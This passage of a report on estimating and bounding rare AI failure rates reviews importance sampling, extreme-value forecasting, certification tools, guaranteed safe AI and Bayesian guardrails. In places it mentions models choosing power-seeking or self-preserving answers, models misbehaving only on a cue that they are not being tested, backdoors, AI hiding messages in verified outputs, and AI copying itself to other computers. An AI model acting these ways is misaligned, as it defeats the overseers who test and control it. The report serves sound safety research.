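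Researchers have therefore tried to estimate failure rates that are too low to show up in a test of practical size. They either make failures artificially common and then correct for this, or extrapolate from less extreme behaviour. Most of these methods estimate the failure rate but do not bound it.

### Making failures more common

**Importance sampling** draws answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then gives each failure less weight. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the altered one gives it with probability q(x), a failing answer x has weight p(x)/q(x).

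For example, suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the altered version gives the same answers once in ten. The altered version is 100,000 times more likely to give each harmful answer, so each one counts as 10⁻⁵ of a failure. A thousand samples from the altered version contain about 100 harmful answers, so the estimated failure rate of the original is 100 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

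Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five fairly small open models. They first asked each model 313 harmful questions without trying to get around its safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely wording, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Testers who ask each question only once therefore miss most of the questions that can produce a harmful answer.

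The researchers then made unsafe versions of the models by adjusting their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used these versions to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain counting needs. But they checked their estimates against counts from only 10,000 plain samples, so nobody has confirmed the much lower figures they also report. One of these is 5 × 10⁻¹², for a single question to Phi-4. Checking it by counting would take hundreds of billions of samples.

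Importance sampling can also fail without any visible sign. If the altered model hardly ever produces a kind of harmful answer that the original produces, the sample will probably contain no answers of that kind, and the estimate will be too low.

Liu and colleagues use the unaltered model. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy those that seem most likely to fail, drop some of the others, and divide the probability among the copies so that the total stays the same. They prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions.

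An unbiased estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong in individual runs. Counting failures in 1,000 ordinary samples gives an unbiased estimate, but for a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per sample, that estimate is zero 99.9% of the time. The average is correct only because a few runs give an estimate about a thousand times too high.

A regulator would rather have a bound on the probability of failure than an estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates rigorous upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. Plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, which the paper raises by steering the model towards harmful text. The raised lower bound can prove that a model breaks a limit, but showing that it complies requires an upper bound below the limit.

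### Extrapolating from a model's internal state

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, compared four estimation methods in a setting where they could find out the right answers. They gave three tiny language models random text of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They used each method to estimate how likely a model was to choose a particular token (a word or part of one) next.

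The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probability of each output token, then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with about 65,000 runs, too few for plain counting to find most of the tokens even once.

The table gives the average error for models with one, two and four layers. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the error is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate that is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high has an error of about 1.5.

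| Method | How it works | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Gives every token the same estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the top score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Recombines parts of the model's internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | Importance sampling that adjusts each input token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
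| Metropolis–Hastings | Importance sampling that searches for whole inputs favouring the token | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and all four methods beat the constant on average. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who does not know the true probabilities cannot do this, so errors in practice could be larger.

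Quadratic Logit Decomposition is a form of **activation extrapolation**, which estimates the chance of a failure without having to find one. It splits each recorded internal state into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts vary independently. Wu and Hilton found that extra samples eventually stopped helping, which suggests the parts were not independent.

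*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the procedure only makes the parts uncorrelated, and that extreme activations are too common for this to be enough. As a result, most of the procedure's estimates are too high. The paper's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For instance, if each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the whole series has a probability of 10⁻⁹.

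Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling needs examples of the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate, at about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Testers would face a similar problem with a model that misbehaved only on a cue they could not produce, which might be a sign that the model is no longer being tested.

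### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may care less about one question than about the worst of the millions that users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, forecast this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. Their method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* has five steps:

1. Sample some queries, perhaps 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
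2. For each query, find the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

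A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 topics, mostly dangerous chemicals and pathogens. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each topic and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts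 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

These tests mostly used the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also forecast how often system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast frequency was off by a factor of about 11.

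The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because the line on a logarithmic graph would need to be only slightly longer. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested.

### Certifying a neural network

The certification scheme in Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* has two stages: a regulator sets the limit, and the developer tests the system against it. The system has to withstand stated disturbances, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The testing tool, RoMA, works in four steps:

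1. RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of an input that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the likeliest wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, and rescales them if they do not.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would cross a set confidence level.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

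Levy and Perl cite two checks of RoMA. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its results differed from exact counts by less than 1%. On text with random typing errors, it estimated the share of correct results as 94.44% when the true share was 94.61%, and as 93.94% when the true share was 93.84%. These are good results for common failures, but an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a target of 10⁻⁹, so the checks don't show whether RoMA can measure rates that low.

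The braking system in their example has a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, but they report no measured rate for it. By their formula, a million test images would leave a margin of about 0.15% at 99% confidence, so the developer could not certify any rate below that. Observing no failures in a million images would by itself support a bound of about 0.0005%, roughly 300 times lower.

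The example also mixes units, because the target is per hour but the tool measures failures per image. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 108,000 images.

Language models are even harder to certify. Levy and Perl acknowledge that when the input contains random typing errors, the confidence scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. They suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores pass, but the certificate then covers fewer of the situations that users will create.

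### When use differs from the sample

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the estimated chance that a model will give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimate for Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%. Rewording another question raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from zero to 14%.

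The researchers respond by estimating the risk for many questions and using those estimates to forecast the highest risk among future questions. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers had shuffled 7,725 rewordings and used 30% of them to predict the other 70%. The new questions therefore came from the same source as the old ones, and there were only about twice as many of them.

Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past conversations or a small trial release, though neither shows what users and attackers will do later. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. But widening the distribution lowers the probability of any one input, so the tester would have to estimate rates far below 10⁻⁹.

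*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proof to reduce the number of tests. If an engineer can prove that a program works on all but a millionth of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, testers can show a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ by showing that the program fails on at most one in 1,000 of the remaining inputs. This takes about 3,000 samples instead of three billion. But the calculation assumes that the engineer knows exactly how often each input occurs, and nobody knows this for a general-purpose model.

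### When the tail changes shape

RoMA and the forecasting method both assume that rare behaviour continues a pattern visible in more common behaviour. Small errors in that pattern can cause large errors in the estimated probability of very rare events. Under a normal distribution, for example, a result at least six standard deviations above the average has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, the true probability of that result is 25 times higher.

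The same happens with the forecasting line. Suppose that the worst of 1,000 queries has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the exponent shrinks by 10% with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of a billion queries has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰·⁶. If it shrinks by 20%, the probability is about 10⁻⁵·², which is about 240,000 times higher. Jones and colleagues estimate the slope from ten queries and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

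The sample may also contain no pattern to extrapolate. If the model misbehaves only on a rare cue, a small sample will almost certainly miss that cue, and the model's behaviour on other queries may not reveal the problem. Importance sampling assumes no shape for the tail, but it would also miss the cue unless the altered inputs happened to include it.

### The lowest figures each method supports

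The table lists the lowest failure rate for which each method has support, either from a comparison with known answers or from a valid statistical margin.

| Method | Event | Lowest credible figure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to one fixed question | About 10⁻⁴ | Estimate |
| Importance sampling, Wu and Hilton | A tiny model choosing one particular token after random text | About 10⁻⁹, often wrong by a factor of several | Estimate |
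| Activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton | The same | About 10⁻⁹, with larger errors | Estimate |
| Extreme-value forecasting, Jones and colleagues | A query that makes the model likely to give a key piece of dangerous information | About 10⁻⁵ of queries, typically wrong by a factor of six or seven | Estimate |
| gRoMA, Levy and Perl | A wrong classification of a randomly disturbed image | About 1.5 × 10⁻³ from a million images | Bound, if the scores are normal |

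Only Wu and Hilton's methods estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, and the event they measure has no bearing on safety. For harmful answers from models that people use, the lowest credible figures are between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Even at one in 100,000, a model answering a billion queries a day would give 10,000 harmful answers daily.

The estimates can nevertheless help developers compare models that seem equally safe when each question is asked only once. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of Angell and colleagues' questions harmfully on the first try. Over 10,000 tries per question, Llama answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

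### From a bad answer to a catastrophe

A catastrophe caused by AI would probably take many linked actions, and a failure rate per query does not show how failures cluster. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 harmful actions in a row, and two models each take a harmful action once in a million actions. The first model's failures are independent, so its probability of completing the sequence is 10⁻¹²⁰. The second behaves well in all but one task in a million, but every action in that task is harmful, so it completes the sequence once in a million tasks. A tester who samples single actions would measure the same failure rate for both.

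Testers can instead treat each whole task, or episode, as one trial. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for systems that act over many steps, and bounds the probability that an episode ends in failure. In its example, the highest acceptable probability is 5%. Testers would need 59 episodes without a failure to support that limit at 95% confidence. A limit of 10⁻⁸ per episode would require about 300 million failure-free episodes, each long and realistic enough for a catastrophe to develop.

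Importance sampling does not easily extend to long tasks either. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before responding. They show how to extend the formula to conversations, but the tester then needs a simulated user that behaves like real users. The formula also multiplies together the corrections p/q from every turn, so if each is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final weight after 20 turns is wrong by a factor of about a million.

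Even a perfect rate per query leaves most of the calculation undone. If people send N queries a year, a fraction p receive harmful answers, and each harmful answer has a probability c of leading to catastrophe, then

expected catastrophes per year = N × p × c.

A model that answers a billion queries a day with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ gives 365 harmful answers a year. Meeting Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ a year then requires c, the probability that a harmful answer causes a catastrophe, to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Ten years without a catastrophe would include 3,650 harmful answers, which would show only that c is below about 8 × 10⁻⁴. Any lower estimate has to come from a theory of how harmful answers lead to catastrophes, because samples of model behaviour don't contain that information.

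The formula also assumes that every catastrophe begins with an answer that a judge would recognise as harmful. An AI agent could instead cause one through a series of ordinary tasks, such as copying a file, renting a server and opening an account. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. A tester who judged such a system's answers one at a time might record no failures.

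## Guarantees proved against a model of the world

To bound the probability of a catastrophe, a developer needs a theory of what happens after an AI system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes writing that theory as mathematics and proving that the system's actions are acceptable under it. Its 17 authors include Russell and Tegmark, so the proposal is partly Russell's own answer to what should replace empirical alignment.

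### Why the proposal goes beyond testing

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can produce numerical estimates of failure rates. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. For someone with no prior knowledge of the vehicle, the probability of this is about 63%, and the 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. The inference fails if conditions change, for example if people drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

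Testers can also miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could even use cryptography to give a model a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues think a better understanding of neural networks could strengthen the evidence from tests. But they expect that developers will need an explicit model of the world for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

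They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The lower rate is still up to 4 in 10,000 a year, or 40,000 times Russell's limit for AI.

### Three components and their levels

In the usual design, the verifier checks each of an AI system's proposed actions against the world model and the safety specification, so nobody has to understand the neural network behind the proposal.

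Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
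| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. At levels 6 and 7, the calculated figure approaches a correct bound as the computer runs longer, but at any point the search may have missed a way the system could fail. The figure is therefore an estimate, although the paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI includes it.

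Specifications are often easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers building a self-driving car, for example, can define a collision but cannot easily define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the recipient and the world. Engineers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable AI system might satisfy it while still doing harm.

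An AI system might also hide a message in a proposal that passes the check. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only acceptable one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, so its response would convey at most one bit of information. Without this requirement, a choice among 1,024 acceptable solutions could convey 10 bits.

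### How a proof produces a number

One of Ammann's example guarantees is that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while operating. An invented example shows how a proof can produce such a figure.

Suppose that a controller cools a chemical store that starts at 0°C. According to the world model, the temperature rises by one degree in any minute with a probability of at most 10%, whatever happened before. Otherwise it falls by one degree, or stays at 0°C if it is already there. The specification is that the store must not reach 15°C within a year. The proof has four steps:

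1. Engineers give each temperature x a danger score, V(x) = 9^(x − 15). The score is 1 at 15°C and nine times smaller for each degree below that.
2. They check that the score does not rise on average. In the worst case allowed by the model, a score V becomes 9V with a probability of 10% and V/9 with a probability of 90%, and 0.1 × 9V + 0.9 × V/9 = V.
3. They deal separately with 0°C, where the temperature cannot fall. There the score rises on average by 0.8 × 9⁻¹⁵ a minute.
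4. A store that reaches 15°C has a score of 1, so the probability of reaching it within n minutes is at most the average score by then, which is at most (1 + 0.8n) × 9⁻¹⁵.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is below Russell's limit. The engineers could establish this without observing the store for hundreds of millions of years, because they only had to measure how often the temperature rises by one degree. The proof uses the frequency of these common rises to derive a bound on a very rare event.

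Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Finding one for a real system can be very difficult, but checking one is much easier.

The bound depends heavily on the world model. If the temperature actually rose in 20% of minutes, the same method would give a bound of about 3 in 10,000, more than 140,000 times higher. If a fire broke out, the world model would not apply.

A proof can remove mistakes in calculation, but it leaves uncertainty about the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the chemical store's total risk below 10⁻⁸ a year, ε would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per minute.

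### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that carried NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating that part would reduce a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

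Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus in a complete human body over several years to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require detailed measurements of the body's starting state.

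Ammann replies that a world model has to be true but need not be exact. Engineers can use a **sound overapproximation**, a model that allows for everything the real system might do and possibly more. A simplified version of the paper's self-driving example shows how this works. Suppose that a car reacts within 0.2 seconds and that its brakes reduce its speed by at least 6 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it stops within

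20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 37 metres.

The engineers need to know only that the brakes are at least this effective, not the exact friction of the road. If the sensors always detect a stationary obstacle from 50 metres away, the car cannot hit it. But on snow the brakes might be only half as effective. The car would then need 71 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 40 km/h.

Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a monitor that checks whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that follows a smaller set of core safety rules. A backup also helps with Dickson's objection that guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann describes a design in which engineers verify the main controller only a couple of steps ahead, as long as a simpler controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. The car travels 4 metres in two 0.1-second steps, so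 the simpler controller would have to take over when an obstacle was about 41 metres away.

This works for a car because a stationary car is usually safe. An equivalent is harder to identify for an AI system that has already copied itself onto other people's computers.

Ammann's answer to the virus example is also an overapproximation. Scientists would check whether any protein made by the virus could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface, instead of simulating a body. This makes the problem much smaller but does not solve it. Ammann accepts that the check would rule out some useful gene therapies, and that the full defence against pathogens she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. The check also covers only infection, and Dickson mentions that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a cell with gene-editing tools.

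The proposal aims to put a bound on the probability of failure, and its specification can allow for some chance of harm. Martinez Suñe, a formal-verification researcher who later joined the British programme described below, made this point in correcting Dickson, who had written that the proposal's supporters mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. A verifier may sometimes prove that the probability of failure is zero, but only relative to the world model.

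Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince people that the world model is accurate. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in those assumptions, which may still be false.

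Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a good enough world model must be possible, because an AI system could carry out a complicated plan to take control only if it could predict the world well. But a model good enough to find one plan that works may not be good enough for a verifier, which has to recognise every dangerous plan.

A regulator would also need to tell whether the machine being inspected is the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but still lists the problem as open in *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

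More importantly for Russell's demand, Ammann also concedes that she does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits areas that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She hopes to cover many areas by building many narrow systems. Bengio, her co-author, would instead use AI to weigh many possible world models ("Bounding harm across competing theories").

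### Does complexity theory rule it out?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that guarantees for highly capable AI run into mathematical limits. One of the paper's five arguments is that checking whether an AI system is safe is coNP-complete, even if the specification tolerates some error. In a coNP problem, one counterexample is enough to show quickly that the answer is no. Here, a counterexample is an input that makes the system do harm, and showing that none exists may mean checking every input. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in coNP, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case.

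A system with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible combinations. A computer that checked a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that the verifier has to rule out catastrophic harm for every possible input. Under these assumptions, no known method can efficiently verify every such system. But an engineer only has to verify the system she is building, and she can design it to be easy to verify. For example, the stopping-distance formula covers infinitely many combinations of reaction time and braking strength in one line. A verifier can also reject any action that it cannot prove safe. Such a verifier would reject some safe actions, but it would not approve any that violated the specification according to the world model.

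Worst-case hardness therefore does not rule out systems designed for verification. Yao partly allows for this, since one of the paper's three options is to limit what AI systems can do so that verification remains feasible. The other two are to accept some risk that nobody can rule out, or to invent new methods. Yao also claims that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the traditional engineering sense, because engineers cannot list all the ways it might fail. This is too strong for narrow systems, since Yao's survey of earlier work includes a method that has shown promise for verifying neural networks on specific, bounded problems.

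The argument is stronger against attempts to prove that an existing language model is safe, because nobody designed these models for verification. According to Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid this by verifying the model's actions instead, but then they need a world model that covers everything those actions might affect.

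### How ARIA changed direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has committed £59 million to developing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, who has since replaced him, the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees.

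That November, ARIA cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research and moved its £18 million budget to verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for AI that controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

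ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the 2026 programme plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A gatekeeper at a power station offers no protection when somebody uses the same AI model elsewhere without one, but ARIA did not conclude that the mathematics had failed.

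ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The agency is still recruiting teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026.

The programme has produced little evidence so far about failure rates. The programme page describes one earlier project in detail, on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI. The page mentions no deployed AI system with a proven bound on its failure rate.

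### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs of software used to take an enormous amount of work. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann writes that verifying seL4, an operating system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

AI is reducing the effort this work takes. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary AI models succeeded at writing verified code 82%, 44% and 27% of the time in the three proof languages tested. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a very widely used compression library, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Ammann was inviting applications for ARIA funding and had reason to choose encouraging examples,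 but nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small separate program checks it.

People still have to decide what to prove. A program that copied every file without compressing it would also return the original data, so it would meet the specification for zlib that Ammann describes. She acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". To find errors that the proofs miss, ARIA will have an independent team attack the verified software during every eight-week round of work.

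These results fit Dickson's expectations fairly well. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with world models and specifications until it was already dangerously capable. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will find gaps in specifications by suggesting surprising counterexamples, but the successes she reports so far are in writing code and proofs.

### Systems that have a guarantee today

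The table lists systems that Ammann and Dickson discuss. In each case, the guarantee covers much less than the safety of the whole system.

| System | What engineers have proved | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The code meets its specification | Attacks on the physical hardware |
| Perseverance's landing software | The software will not fail because of its own bugs | Whether the lander lands safely |
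| zlib in Lean | Decompression returns the original data | Whether files get smaller |
| Autonomous vehicles | Some properties of the vehicle's onboard model | Whether the vehicle crashes |

Verified software has also withstood attack. Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA funded verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Expert teams failed to break into the software.

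No general-purpose AI system has a comparable guarantee against catastrophe. Verified software could still make such a system safer to run, for example by preventing it from reaching the internet through a bug in the program that contains it. Such software would not prevent people from acting on harmful advice from the system.

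## Bounding harm across competing theories

A proof based on one world model may not hold if that model is wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, would instead keep many models, or theories, and weight each by how well it explains the data. A guardrail would block an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gave it too high a probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when this approach bounds the true probability of harm.

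The competing theories are like a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee always acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability cannot exceed that figure. The method also drops theories that fit the data badly.

### The two bounds

A theory τ gives a probability for every possible set of observations. It starts with a prior weight P(τ), and after the data D its weight becomes

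P(τ|D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D|τ),

rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Each theory also gives a probability h(τ) that a proposed action will cause harm. The true theory, τ*, gives the true probability h(τ*), but nobody knows which theory it is.

The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product P(τ|D) × h(τ). After enough observations, the true theory τ* has the largest posterior weight, so another theory can have a larger product only if its h is higher. The chosen theory's h is therefore at least as high as h(τ*). This bound requires the theories to be distinct and the true theory to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. It does not specify how many observations are enough.

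An AI agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this general case, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest h among the theories it keeps is the bound. If

α < δ × P(τ*),

the bound holds for every action at every time, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The reason is that data produced by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. The chance that its weight ever falls below a twentieth of its prior weight, for example, is at most 5%. The general bound still needs the true theory to be on the list, and whoever sets α needs to know how small its prior weight might be.

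### An example with three theories

Suppose an AI system runs a city's waterworks and proposes a new disinfectant. The engineers give equal prior weight to three theories: the chemical leaves lead pipes alone (A), corrodes them slowly (B) or corrodes them quickly (C). A test on an old pipe has a 99% chance of coming out clean under A, 90% under B and 80% under C. After 20 clean tests, the weights are 86% for A, 12.8% for B and 1.2% for C.

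The guardrail blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of poisoning people. For a switch in one district, the chance is 0.01% under theory A, 1% under B and 30% under C. The independent-data rule uses C, which has the largest product of weight and probability of harm, so the guardrail blocks the switch. The general rule's decision depends on α, and the table shows the highest probability of harm among the theories that rule keeps.

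| Action | α = 0.2 (keeps A) | α = 0.05 (keeps A, B) | α = 0.01 (keeps A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Switch one street | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3%, blocked |
| Switch one district | 0.01% | 1% | 30%, blocked |
| Switch the whole city | 0.01% | 5%, blocked | 90%, blocked |
| Confidence in the bound | Just under 40% | Just under 85% | Just under 97% |

If A is true, all four actions are nearly harmless, and the strictest setting blocks three of them for no benefit. If C is true, the middle setting allows a district switch with a 30% chance of poisoning people. The weighted average across the three theories puts the risk of switching the whole city at 1.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the switch.

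### The exploding slot machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the average payout. Each possible list is a theory, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, which start with equal weights. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, but a payout above a set level makes the machine explode and ends the episode. The design is meant to imitate cases in which profit conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each.

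For comparison, they also tested a guardrail that averaged the theories and an idealized one that used the true theory. With α close to 0, the general rule rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed roughly like the averaging guardrail, though sometimes with both more deaths and lower rewards. The independent-data rule was about as cautious as the general rule with a low α, even though the data did not meet its assumptions.

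With 1,024 equally weighted theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. At larger values of α, the rule still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But these overestimates were mostly for the safer arms, and the rule usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the rule is more useful than a plain average.

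### Scientist AI

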